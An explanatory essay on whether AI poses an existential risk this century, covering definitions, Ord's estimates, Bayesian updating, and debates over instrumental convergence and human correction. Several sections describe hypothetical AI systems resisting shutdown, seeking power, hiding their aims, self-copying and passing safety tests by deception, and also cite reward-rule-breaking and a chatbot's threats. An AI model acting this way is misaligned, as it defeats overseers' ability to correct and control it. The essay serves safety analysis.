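# Is AI an Existential Risk This Century, and What Evidence Would Lower the Estimate?

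## What counts as an existential risk, and how an estimate should move

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control over the future from which humanity never recovers. Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, will cause such a catastrophe. For years the subject was discussed mostly by philosophers and a few computer scientists, but governments took it up in 2023. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord recounts how Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the technique behind current AI, called on governments to respond to the danger. Later in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain convened an international meeting explicitly focused on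 existential risk from AI.

Informed people put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe anywhere from a fraction of 1% to more than half. Some disagree about the world, while others give different numbers because they have different events or periods in mind, so we need to define the terms before weighing the evidence.

### Models, agents and misalignment

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers write a procedure, called training, that sets these numbers automatically. It runs the model on examples, scores the output and adjusts the numbers to improve the score slightly, then repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model scores well, but its developers usually cannot tell from the numbers why.

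The score can be almost anything. In the years before 2020, the leading systems learned to win games. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, improved by making moves and registering whether they led to victory, a method called reinforcement learning. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting how a passage of text continues. Ord estimates that it learns from about a trillion words.

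An agent is a system that takes actions, usually over many steps, in pursuit of a goal. AlphaGo was an agent inside its game. A language model on its own only produces text, and Ord pointed out in 2024 that older AI takeover scenarios, which assumed an agent, did not directly apply to it. He also expected people to build powerful agents out of language models. Developers have since built such agents by connecting a model to tools like a web browser and letting it work through a task step by step.

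Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Training improves a score that is a measurable proxy for what the designers care about, so a system can score well without doing what they want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, uses the term "specification gaming" for a system that finds an unexpected way to satisfy its instructions while violating their intention. It distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and from systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through economies and governments without any single system behaving badly.

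In 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it, an early public example of misalignment. Ord thinks the chatbot was simulating a character who makes threats rather than trying to take revenge, but Microsoft had wanted neither. He adds that language models, unlike game-playing systems, are trained on a vast record of what humans value. He concludes that the difficulty is no longer giving a system information about human values but making it care about them.

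### Broad and narrow definitions of catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The permanence condition excludes most disasters. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, even though a great many people would die. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a similar definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and divides it into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

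Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that defining existential catastrophe as human extinction is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so only premature extinction can count. And the definition leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad, such as an oppressive regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves also notes two awkward features of broader definitions. People living just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent. And AI replacing humans as the dominant beings on Earth need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI successors were themselves intelligent and capable of well-being. Counting every loss of human control as a catastrophe therefore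 involves a value judgement as well as a forecast.

Forecasters need a more precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute chose a much narrower definition for its 2023 study of people who disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or one of two conditions that begins before 2100 and lasts without a break for at least a million years: a world economy under $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars (roughly a hundredth of the 2022 world economy), or a human population under one million.

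Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to steer its own future. An example would be a world in 2090 where eight billion people live in comfort, but AI systems run an economy several times larger than today's and make every decision of consequence, and no vote, strike or revolt will ever change that. Grey and Segerie list disempowerment among existential risks, and it fits Bostrom's and Ord's wording if such a life falls far short of what humanity could have had. This example would not count under the Institute's definition, because its population is 8,000 times the population threshold and its economy is several hundred times the economic threshold. The Institute's researchers separately asked participants when AI will have displaced humans as the primary force that determines the future, and remarked that not every participant would regard this as a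 bad outcome.

Every catastrophe in the narrow sense is also one in the broad sense, so nobody's estimate for the narrow event should exceed their estimate for the broad one. It can be much lower, and a forecaster can without contradiction give 1% to extinction or collapse and 15% to the wider category. Evidence can also change one estimate much more than the other. Proof that no AI system could physically kill every human being would sharply lower the narrow estimate but barely change the estimated chance of disempowerment.

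Even within the broad definition, people differ over which routes to catastrophe count as "AI risk". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) could not tell which routes Ord's figure for "unaligned" AI covers. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control. But AI could also cause a catastrophe if a well-meaning system made a mistake, if a system obeyed a power-hungry owner, or if AI unsettled the balance between nuclear powers. If Ord's figure covers only the seizure of control, his total for AI should be higher than the figure he published.

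### A credible route, or a probability that demands action

People who say that AI "is an existential risk" may mean that AI could plausibly lead to catastrophe, or that the probability of catastrophe is high enough to demand action now. These two claims need different support.

A catastrophe can be clearly possible and still very unlikely, as asteroids show. An asteroid about ten kilometres across very probably killed the dinosaurs, so the danger from such an impact is beyond serious doubt. Astronomers put the chance of one at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, and at least a hundred times lower in the coming century, because they have plotted the paths of the large asteroids they know of. The United States still paid for a programme to find them. One country could afford the search, and a tiny chance of losing everything justified the price. The probability that "demands action"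 therefore depends on how much people must give up to act. It would take a far higher probability to justify halting a technology on which companies and governments have staked a great deal.

The claim that there is a credible route from AI to existential catastrophe has wide though not universal support. *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers and collects arguments, concludes that the balance of evidence suggests a substantial risk and that no argument known to the group is conclusive. The page also records the main general objection, which is that human extinction is rare, so its probability should start very low and untested informal reasoning should not raise it far. Someone who accepts this objection can agree that every step of the route is possible and still think the chance is minute.

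The two camps are closer on how high a probability would matter than on their estimates of the risk. A participant on the sceptical side of the Institute's study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even a 0.1% chance that everyone alive dies amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree that a 10% chance over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society, but they hold that such forecasts are far too unreliable to guide policy. That is different from believing the risk is low, so evidence that lowers other people's estimates would not answer their objection.

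### Ord's estimates as a scale

A figure such as 10% means little without others to compare it with. Ord published a table of estimates for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* and discussed it with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
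| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

These estimates are Ord's own judgements. He told his interviewers that he had deliberately kept the table separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that he did not expect readers to feel compelled by his numbers. He gave them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these dangers and call them only "serious" or "severe". In the table's caption he warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA thought even that margin was surprisingly narrow for such a topic.

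The rows also differ greatly in the evidence behind them. Natural risks have a track record. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if nature had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each of them, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far smaller than 1% a century, and Ord puts it at about one in 10,000. AI has no such record. Ord gets his 10% by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future.

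Ord's total of one in six already allows for people noticing the danger and responding. If the world mostly kept ignoring these risks, he would put the total at about one in three. A sensible law or a safety breakthrough should therefore lower the estimate only if it makes the response better than he expected. By February 2024, he thought that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, but that it was unclear whether changes in AI had raised or lowered its risk. None of the rounded figures had changed much.

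### The period matters

Ord's hundred years run from 2020 to about 2120. The Institute's question ends at 2100, which was 77 years away when the study took place. If the danger were spread evenly, a 10% risk over a hundred years would come to about 7.8% over 77. Ord also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return. If humans lost control for good in 2095 and died out in 2130, he would date the catastrophe to 2095. Under the Institute's wording, it would count only if the collapse had begun before 2100.

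How the risk is distributed over time matters more than the end date. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year. If the same risk is concentrated in a 20-year transition, when AI overtakes human abilities and either stays under control or does not, it is about 0.5% a year during that period and close to zero before and after.

If the risk is spread evenly over the century, ten years without a catastrophe lower the estimate from 10% to about 9%, because 90 of the 100 years remain and the chance of a catastrophe in them is 1 − 0.9^(90/100). If the risk instead falls entirely within the 20-year transition, and those ten years were its first half, the estimate drops to 1 − 0.9^(10/20), or about 5%.

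A decade that passes before advanced AI exists can lower the estimate only by making it a little less likely that advanced AI arrives before the century is out, because the dangerous period has not begun. If we use Ord's two judgements and spread the 50% chance of arrival evenly over the hundred years, ten years without arrival reduce that chance to about 47% for the other ninety, and the overall risk falls from 10% to about 9.5%. On these assumptions, the observation that "people have been warning about this for years and nothing has happened" justifies lowering the estimate by about half a percentage point. It would deserve much more weight ten years after advanced AI arrived.

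### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

An estimate can fall because the world has become safer or because someone has learned that it was safer all along. Ord illustrates both with climate change. Countries have cut their emissions below the path they would otherwise have followed, which lowered the risk itself. Climate scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which suggested that the most extreme outcomes were less probable than people had feared. In the case of AI, a treaty that restrains developers could lower the risk itself, while a discovery about how trained models behave could show that the risk was already lower than people thought.

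For evidence of either kind, Bayes' rule gives the size of the step, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9: one chance that the catastrophe happens against nine that it does not. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if it is not. Reassuring evidence has a ratio below one. To get from 10% to 1%, the odds must go from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 99, which is a division by 11. The evidence must be 11 times as probable in a world that is heading for no catastrophe as in a world that is heading for one. From 20%, or 1 to 4, the factor is about 25.

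| Starting estimate | Strength of evidence needed to reach 1% | Needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 times | about 53 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 111 times |
| 20% | about 25 times | about 250 times |
| 50% | 99 times | 999 times |

Evidence of that strength is hard to find. Suppose a new model would pass a safety test 95% of the time if no catastrophe lay ahead, and 80% of the time if one did. The second figure is high because a dangerous model may behave well under test, and because the danger may come from a different model. A pass then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 80/95, which lowers an estimate of 10% to about 8.6%. Lowering the estimate from 10% to 1% would take fourteen such passes, and they would have to be independent of one another. If a model could pass all fourteen tests by the same deception, together they would be little more informative than one.

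How far a result should move the estimate depends on how likely it would be if AI were heading for disaster, compared with how likely it would be if AI were not. Even an impressive, expensive and welcome result should leave the estimate unchanged if it would be equally likely in both cases.

The same rule means that, before a result comes in, the possible changes to an estimate, each weighted by its probability, must cancel out. Philosophers and statisticians call this the conservation of expected evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 25% before learning the answer to a question about AI. There is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise, it would rise to 29.7%. These changes cancel out because 20% of the 18.8-point fall and 80% of the 4.7-point rise both equal 3.76 points. The reassuring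 answer has a likelihood ratio of about five, meaning it is about five times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is.

Their sceptical participant starts with an estimate of 1%. A different, alarming answer, which also has a 20% chance, would raise that estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%.

Anyone who would be reassured by a result must be more worried if it fails to appear, though only slightly if the result was unlikely to begin with. It is therefore a mistake to treat a model's good behaviour under test as a sign of safety and its bad behaviour as a useful warning that also makes the world safer, or to treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment. Similarly, anyone who feels sure that the next few years of research will bring their estimate down to 5% should hold 5% today.

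## The argument that powerful, unpredictable AI could end human control

Without a track record to point to, people who worry about advanced AI rely on an argument, which philosophers and computer scientists have put in many forms. Most forms share five premises:

1. People will probably build advanced AI this century.
2. Advanced AI would change the world as deeply as industry did, and faster.
3. Its builders cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do or how it will behave.
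4. Some of the behaviours they cannot rule out would take control of the future away from humans.
5. Nothing guarantees that people would notice and correct the problem in time.

If all five premises are true, advanced AI could end human control over the future. This is a claim that a credible route to that outcome exists. Estimating how likely it is requires a probability for each premise, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given for a similar list of six.

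The web essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* uses only two premises: AI will probably bring more change in a short time than humans have ever seen, and rapid change is hard to steer when states, companies and AI systems have different interests. The essay concludes only that the outcome might be very bad for people and leaves open how likely that is. The five-premise version makes further claims, including one about how AI systems would behave, which critics have focused on.

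### Will advanced AI arrive, and how fast would it change the world?

Ord estimated a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would be developed within the century. Many researchers expect it sooner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey whose 2,778 respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that a few researchers think such AI already exists. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that intelligence alone makes a system an agent, but he expects people to build agents for commercial reasons, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

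Critics doubt that success at many tasks amounts to general intelligence. In a 2023 Noema essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call it overly reductive to measure human intelligence by performance on a set of tasks, and they point out that AI researchers are far from agreed that superintelligence is possible. The premise can still hold, because it concerns the work AI can do. A system that could run a company, a laboratory or a ministry would raise the question of control even if it lacked some human forms of intelligence.

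Doubt that advanced AI will arrive also lowers the risk estimate only in proportion. Someone who thinks its arrival is half as likely as Ord does should halve his 10% estimate. Someone who accepts his 20% chance that humanity then loses control would have to put the chance of arrival at 0.5% to reach an estimate of 0.1%.

The second premise depends on feedback. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems help write the software and design the chips for their successors, and how each improvement attracts more investment. People can also copy a trained system, so the number of AI workers can grow as fast as the supply of computers. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

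Sceptics reply that new ideas change little until people buy equipment, build factories and train staff. Richards and colleagues add that robotics advances much more slowly than software, because machines can't be copied like files. These are good reasons to expect slower growth than the boldest forecasts predict. But governments, banks and armies already work largely through documents, messages and software, so authority could pass to AI systems long before physical work such as mining is automated. The speed of change matters most for the fifth premise, because slower change would give people more time to find and fix mistakes.

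### Three kinds of unpredictability

People who call AI unpredictable may be talking about which abilities training will produce, how a system will behave in situations unlike its training, or which moves a very capable agent will make.

Abilities are hard to predict because developers train a model to improve a score, and its abilities are a by-product. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a language model's score at predicting text, but they can't tell from that score whether the model will be able to find a security flaw in a program or persuade someone to hand over their savings. Testers have to look for such abilities after training, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI abilities as imprecise and often wrong. A company may therefore release a model without knowing that it can do something dangerous.

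Behaviour in new situations is hard to predict for a different reason. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent trained to open chests with keys, which learned to pursue keys as well as chests. The difference didn't show while keys were scarce, but in an environment full of keys the agent collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and it stripped the forest bare when researchers moved it somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

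A capable agent's moves can be unpredictable even when everyone knows its goal. A club chess player facing a strong engine cannot predict its moves, because if she could, she would be able to play as well as it does, but she can predict with near certainty that it will win. By analogy, people can expect that a far more capable AI system would succeed if it tried to take control, even if they cannot describe how.

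The chess player can predict the result only because she knows the engine is trying to win and because the two sides start with equal forces. If the engine started without most of its pieces, she would probably beat it. The example therefore supports only the conditional claim that an AI system much more capable than people, with comparable resources and a conflicting goal, would probably get its way. It does not show whether the system's goal would conflict with ours.

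Each kind of unpredictability calls for a different remedy. More thorough testing can uncover hidden abilities, but it helps less with behaviour in situations that testers cannot reproduce, such as one in which the system really could escape human control. Unpredictable actions would not matter much if people could be confident that the system was pursuing the goal they wanted, just as a chess engine's surprising moves don't worry the player it is helping.

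Thorstad thinks critics of AI make too much of unpredictable goals. He argues that the standard examples come from very simple systems, and that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to confuse keys with chests. He tested a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would do this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

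That answer is good evidence against an older fear, that a machine would take its instructions too literally to see what people meant, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if it had the power. A model that cared about people would be about as likely to refuse in conversation as one that had merely learned which answer people approve of, so the refusal does little to distinguish them. Rendall and colleagues also point to recent systems that broke rules to obtain a reward, even though they had evidently registered those rules. But Thorstad is right that nobody has yet observed goal misgeneralisation on the scale that a catastrophe would require.

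### Does deep uncertainty justify calm?

Advanced AI could be unpredictable without being dangerous. If nobody can predict what it will do, there seems to be no more reason to expect it to take over than to expect it to cure diseases and keep the peace.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) defends a version of this view in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He agrees that AI will transform society and that nobody can foresee how, but he argues that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or printing either, and that people were right to go ahead with both. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, including extinction. He also suggests that thoughtful people grow more pessimistic the longer they reason about an open future, because destruction is easier to describe than the countless adjustments that hold a society together.

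The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He writes that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people wouldn't know what to expect and wouldn't be reassured by their uncertainty.

Alexander considers three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. One uses the base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened in the past. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity. Alexander replies that about a dozen times in human evolution, a more intelligent species has arisen and wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate depends on which comparison one picks. Richards and colleagues would reject his comparison too, because they argue that intelligence does not decide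 which species survive. Their example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals, most of which were more intelligent than plants.

Another way is to say that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander answers that listing a hundred things the aliens might do does not give each a 1% chance, because the writer can split one outcome into as many items as they like. The last way is to demand proof before assigning any probability above zero. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

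Alexander is right that ignorance does not support a low estimate. But he proposes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and this rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios. If we apply it to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will leave people alive but powerless" and "AI will leave people in charge", the probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of the statements can be true. Ignorance does not support a high estimate either, so his figure of 33% must rest on something else.

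Cowen also argues that the calm of recent decades is ending with or without AI, so refusing to develop it would not bring back a stable world. This argument still stands after the exchange, but it is a reason to go ahead despite the risk and does not establish how large the risk is. In the same essay he supports work on alignment, some of which he has funded. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) later argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case.

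The case would be more convincing with a mechanism. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* observed that an engineer can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without being able to predict the long-term effects of nuclear power. A comparable flaw in the way people build AI would make bad surprises more likely than good ones. Market pressure would have the opposite effect, because developers want products that customers will buy and discard systems that behave badly in ways they can see. Advanced AI will therefore not be a random draw from all possible systems.

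### Why most goals might favour power

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI most often propose a mechanism called instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying switched on is one of these things, because an agent that is off cannot fetch coffee, make paperclips or cure cancer. Money, computers, information and freedom of action also help with almost any task. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because its present goal would probably go unmet if they did. Tarsney suggests that most of these things can be treated as forms of power.

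If this is right, people can know something about how a system will behave without knowing its goal, because systems with very different goals could use similar means. Even a system whose goal is to help people might resist being switched off, because it could no longer help them.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is a random ranking of all ten outcomes, there is a 90% chance that the top-ranked outcome requires staying on.

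In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. Their agents move through a series of states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the possible futures under one choice include a copy of all those under another. Then at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. In many such models, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so most assignments of reward favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

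### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad's paper, posted in June 2026, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims:

- Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim would support a high estimate of existential risk, and the arguments that Thorstad examines mostly support the first. He writes that money is useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To argue that the usefulness of power would lead to catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would find disempowering humanity acceptable.

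The argument requires systems that give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that value something else so highly that it outweighs everything people care about. Misalignment alone is not enough, since a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad finds no good argument that training will produce goals as distorted as the argument requires.

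He objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is mainly about avoiding shutdown. That tendency would make an AI system harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, he argues, but it does not show that the system would try. He also objects that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that avoid shutdown would gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. In the simple example above, replacing the one shutdown outcome with 91 Dreamland outcomes would make Dreamland better than staying on under 91% of random goals. If the count is a reliable guide to behaviour, developers could make AI systems safe by giving them access to a Dreamland.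 If it is not, because a clever agent would see all those states as much the same, then the original count was not a reliable guide either.

His third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of what most possible goals would favour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that does not mean he came close to having them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of possible rankings that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Estimating how likely a trained system is to seek power requires knowing how training shapes its goals, which the theorem does not model.

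The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion by a different method. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that random desires create a bias towards keeping options open, but argued that disempowering people might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

### Replies to Thorstad

In 2025, Tarsney replied to an earlier draft of Thorstad's paper and tried to defend instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions than the theorem makes. In his model, agents face a tree of choices and chance events leading to a finite number of possible outcomes, and they choose the option with the highest expected value according to their goal. To represent ignorance of that goal, he assigns values to the outcomes at random, favouring none in advance. He shows that several kinds of power are convergent goals in this model.

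He also proves a limit on what convergence can predict. If one choice gives access to ten outcomes and another gives access to ten different ones, neither offers more power in a sense that applies to every goal, so we cannot use convergence to predict which the agent will choose. Many real decisions are like this. The prediction is much stronger when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any of 100 outcomes is never worse than being limited to ten of them, and it is strictly better for 90% of random goals.

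On this account, a system that could realistically take control of everything has a general reason to grab power, but a modest AI assistant does not. Experiments on current models may therefore understate the incentive in the more powerful systems people fear. But Tarsney's agents still have random goals, so his result does not answer the objection that training does not choose goals at random. He claims only to have partly defended one premise, and he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

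*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a reply that does not depend on what most goals would favour. An agent with a goal that takes time to achieve must keep running for that time, so it achieves less if it is shut down early. The argument shows that such an agent would count early shutdown as a loss, but not that the loss would outweigh everything else in its goal, which might include doing what its operators ask. Similarly, people with long-term plans lose something when they are dismissed from a job, but most leave without resisting.

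Rendall and colleagues put more weight on competition. States and companies will build the most powerful AI systems to serve their own interests, and those that do not prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. Thorstad asks for specific assumptions about how AI systems acquire their goals, and this is one. Its weakness is that a system can gain power for its owner without taking control itself. Competition makes dangerous concentrations of power more likely, but whether humans or AI systems hold that power still depends on alignment.

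Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than the fourth premise makes. He denies that anyone has shown catastrophic power-seeking to be likely across a wide range of agents, but the premise requires only that some system behaves this way and that others fail to contain it. Very few people try to seize a country, but a few have succeeded. With thousands of different AI systems in use, a small chance for each could become a large chance overall. The argument then depends on how small the chance is for each system, and instrumental convergence was supposed to be the reason to think it was not negligible.

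An estimate should therefore fall to the extent that it relied on a general tendency of intelligent agents to seek power. After reading Thorstad, someone who believed that almost any advanced AI would try to take over should lower their estimate a good deal, while someone who thought this merely possible, because nobody knows what goals training produces, has less reason to change their mind. Showing that the argument for a general tendency fails is weaker evidence than showing that the tendency does not exist.

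### Would people correct the problem in time?

People have made most technologies safer by trial and error, as engineers did by investigating boiler explosions and aircraft crashes. Richards and colleagues expect people to be able to do the same with AI. Before an AI system could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories, power stations and data centre construction. Before it could kill on a large scale by itself, governments would have to give it control over weapons of mass destruction. Each step would be slow and visible, and people could stop at any of them. Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints and expect them to give warning when the risk is becoming serious.

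Rendall and colleagues doubt that people would act on the warning. A very capable system could spread copies of itself, hide its aims or persuade people to leave it running, so people might be unable to switch it off by the time they wanted to. Companies and governments competing to develop AI also have reasons to overlook warnings. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious project could decide the outcome for everyone. Apparent success might also make people complacent, as Rendall and colleagues think decades without a nuclear war have done.

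Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here, C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things that have serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap, G, widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have had more capacity than they needed. A constant gap may also already be unsafe.

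As stated, the fifth premise is almost trivially true, since no technology is guaranteed to be corrected in time. It supports a high risk estimate only if correction is likely to fail, which depends on what the early failures look like. If weaker systems fail first, in ways that people notice and survive, checkpoints should lower the risk considerably. But if a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it, they may see nothing wrong at any checkpoint. Which of these to expect is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of a larger question, and people who agree about nearly everything else disagree about it.

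### Killing everyone is hard

Even if an AI system escaped human control and did great harm, humanity might survive. Richards and colleagues list three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting it, and altering the environment it depends on. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with its energy, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would presumably recognize that it needed them.

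Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described its 2025 work on whether AI could cause human extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he and his colleagues found this conceivable but extremely difficult. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes and pandemics a greater threat. Vermeer still recommends stronger safety measures but does not want to shut down AI research. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* similarly finds that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

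Sienicki and Sienicki explain why extinction is much harder to cause than disaster. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and some could adapt even if a catastrophe destroyed most institutions. An extinction scenario must account for how the harm begins, how it spreads worldwide, why nobody manages to stop it, and why no group survives and recovers. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the rest. For example, an AI system that could disrupt every bank on Earth might still be unable to harm people in a remote fishing village that has never relied on banks.

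All this should lower the estimated probability of extinction, perhaps by a lot, but disempowerment does not require killing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and then lose any realistic way of taking them back. People who have handed over decisions but can still replace the systems, or change the institutions that rely on them, have not been permanently disempowered.

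The argument from dependence also works differently for disempowerment. A system that relied on people to run its power stations would have a reason both to keep them alive and to control what they did. But people who can stop the electricity have some bargaining power, so dependence also lowers the chance of disempowerment while it lasts. If AI systems gained control first and then automated the work, they could later do without people, and a catastrophe that started as disempowerment might end in extinction.

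A different challenge to the broad estimate comes from the philosopher Adam Bales, who, as Thorstad notes, distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and argues that many of the outcomes they cover fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### Theoretical results that would lower the estimate

The most valuable theoretical result would be a sound argument that the training methods developers use do not produce catastrophic power-seeking. The argument would have to cover systems much more capable than today's, in situations unlike their training. Under Ord's two judgements, a result that cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 2% would lower the overall risk from 10% to 1%. A reassuring theorem about random goals could not do this, because Thorstad's objection to the alarming theorems would apply to it too.

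Another development that would lower the estimate is a design that makes an AI system accept shutdown and keeps working as the system becomes more capable. Thorstad's Dreamland is a sketch of such a design inside one mathematical model. To lower the estimate much, a working design would have to be practical enough for developers to use in a race, since it would do little good if only the most careful developers adopted it.

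A third result would show when good behaviour in tests guarantees good behaviour elsewhere. Suppose, as before, that a new model would pass a safety test 95% of the time if no catastrophe lay ahead. If it would pass only 10% of the time, instead of 80%, when a catastrophe did lie ahead, a single pass would lower a 10% estimate of the risk to about 1.2%, instead of 8.6%. The result would have to apply to every system capable of causing a catastrophe, because if the danger came from an untested model, the tested one would be more likely to pass despite the coming catastrophe.

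Economic theory could also lower the estimates by showing convincingly that factories, experiments and institutions will keep AI progress gradual. People would then have more time to correct mistakes, though the extra time would help little if the important failures stayed hidden. Showing that AI systems will depend on human labour for the rest of the century would lower the estimates for both extinction and disempowerment, especially extinction.

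## Estimates built from steps and from historical comparison

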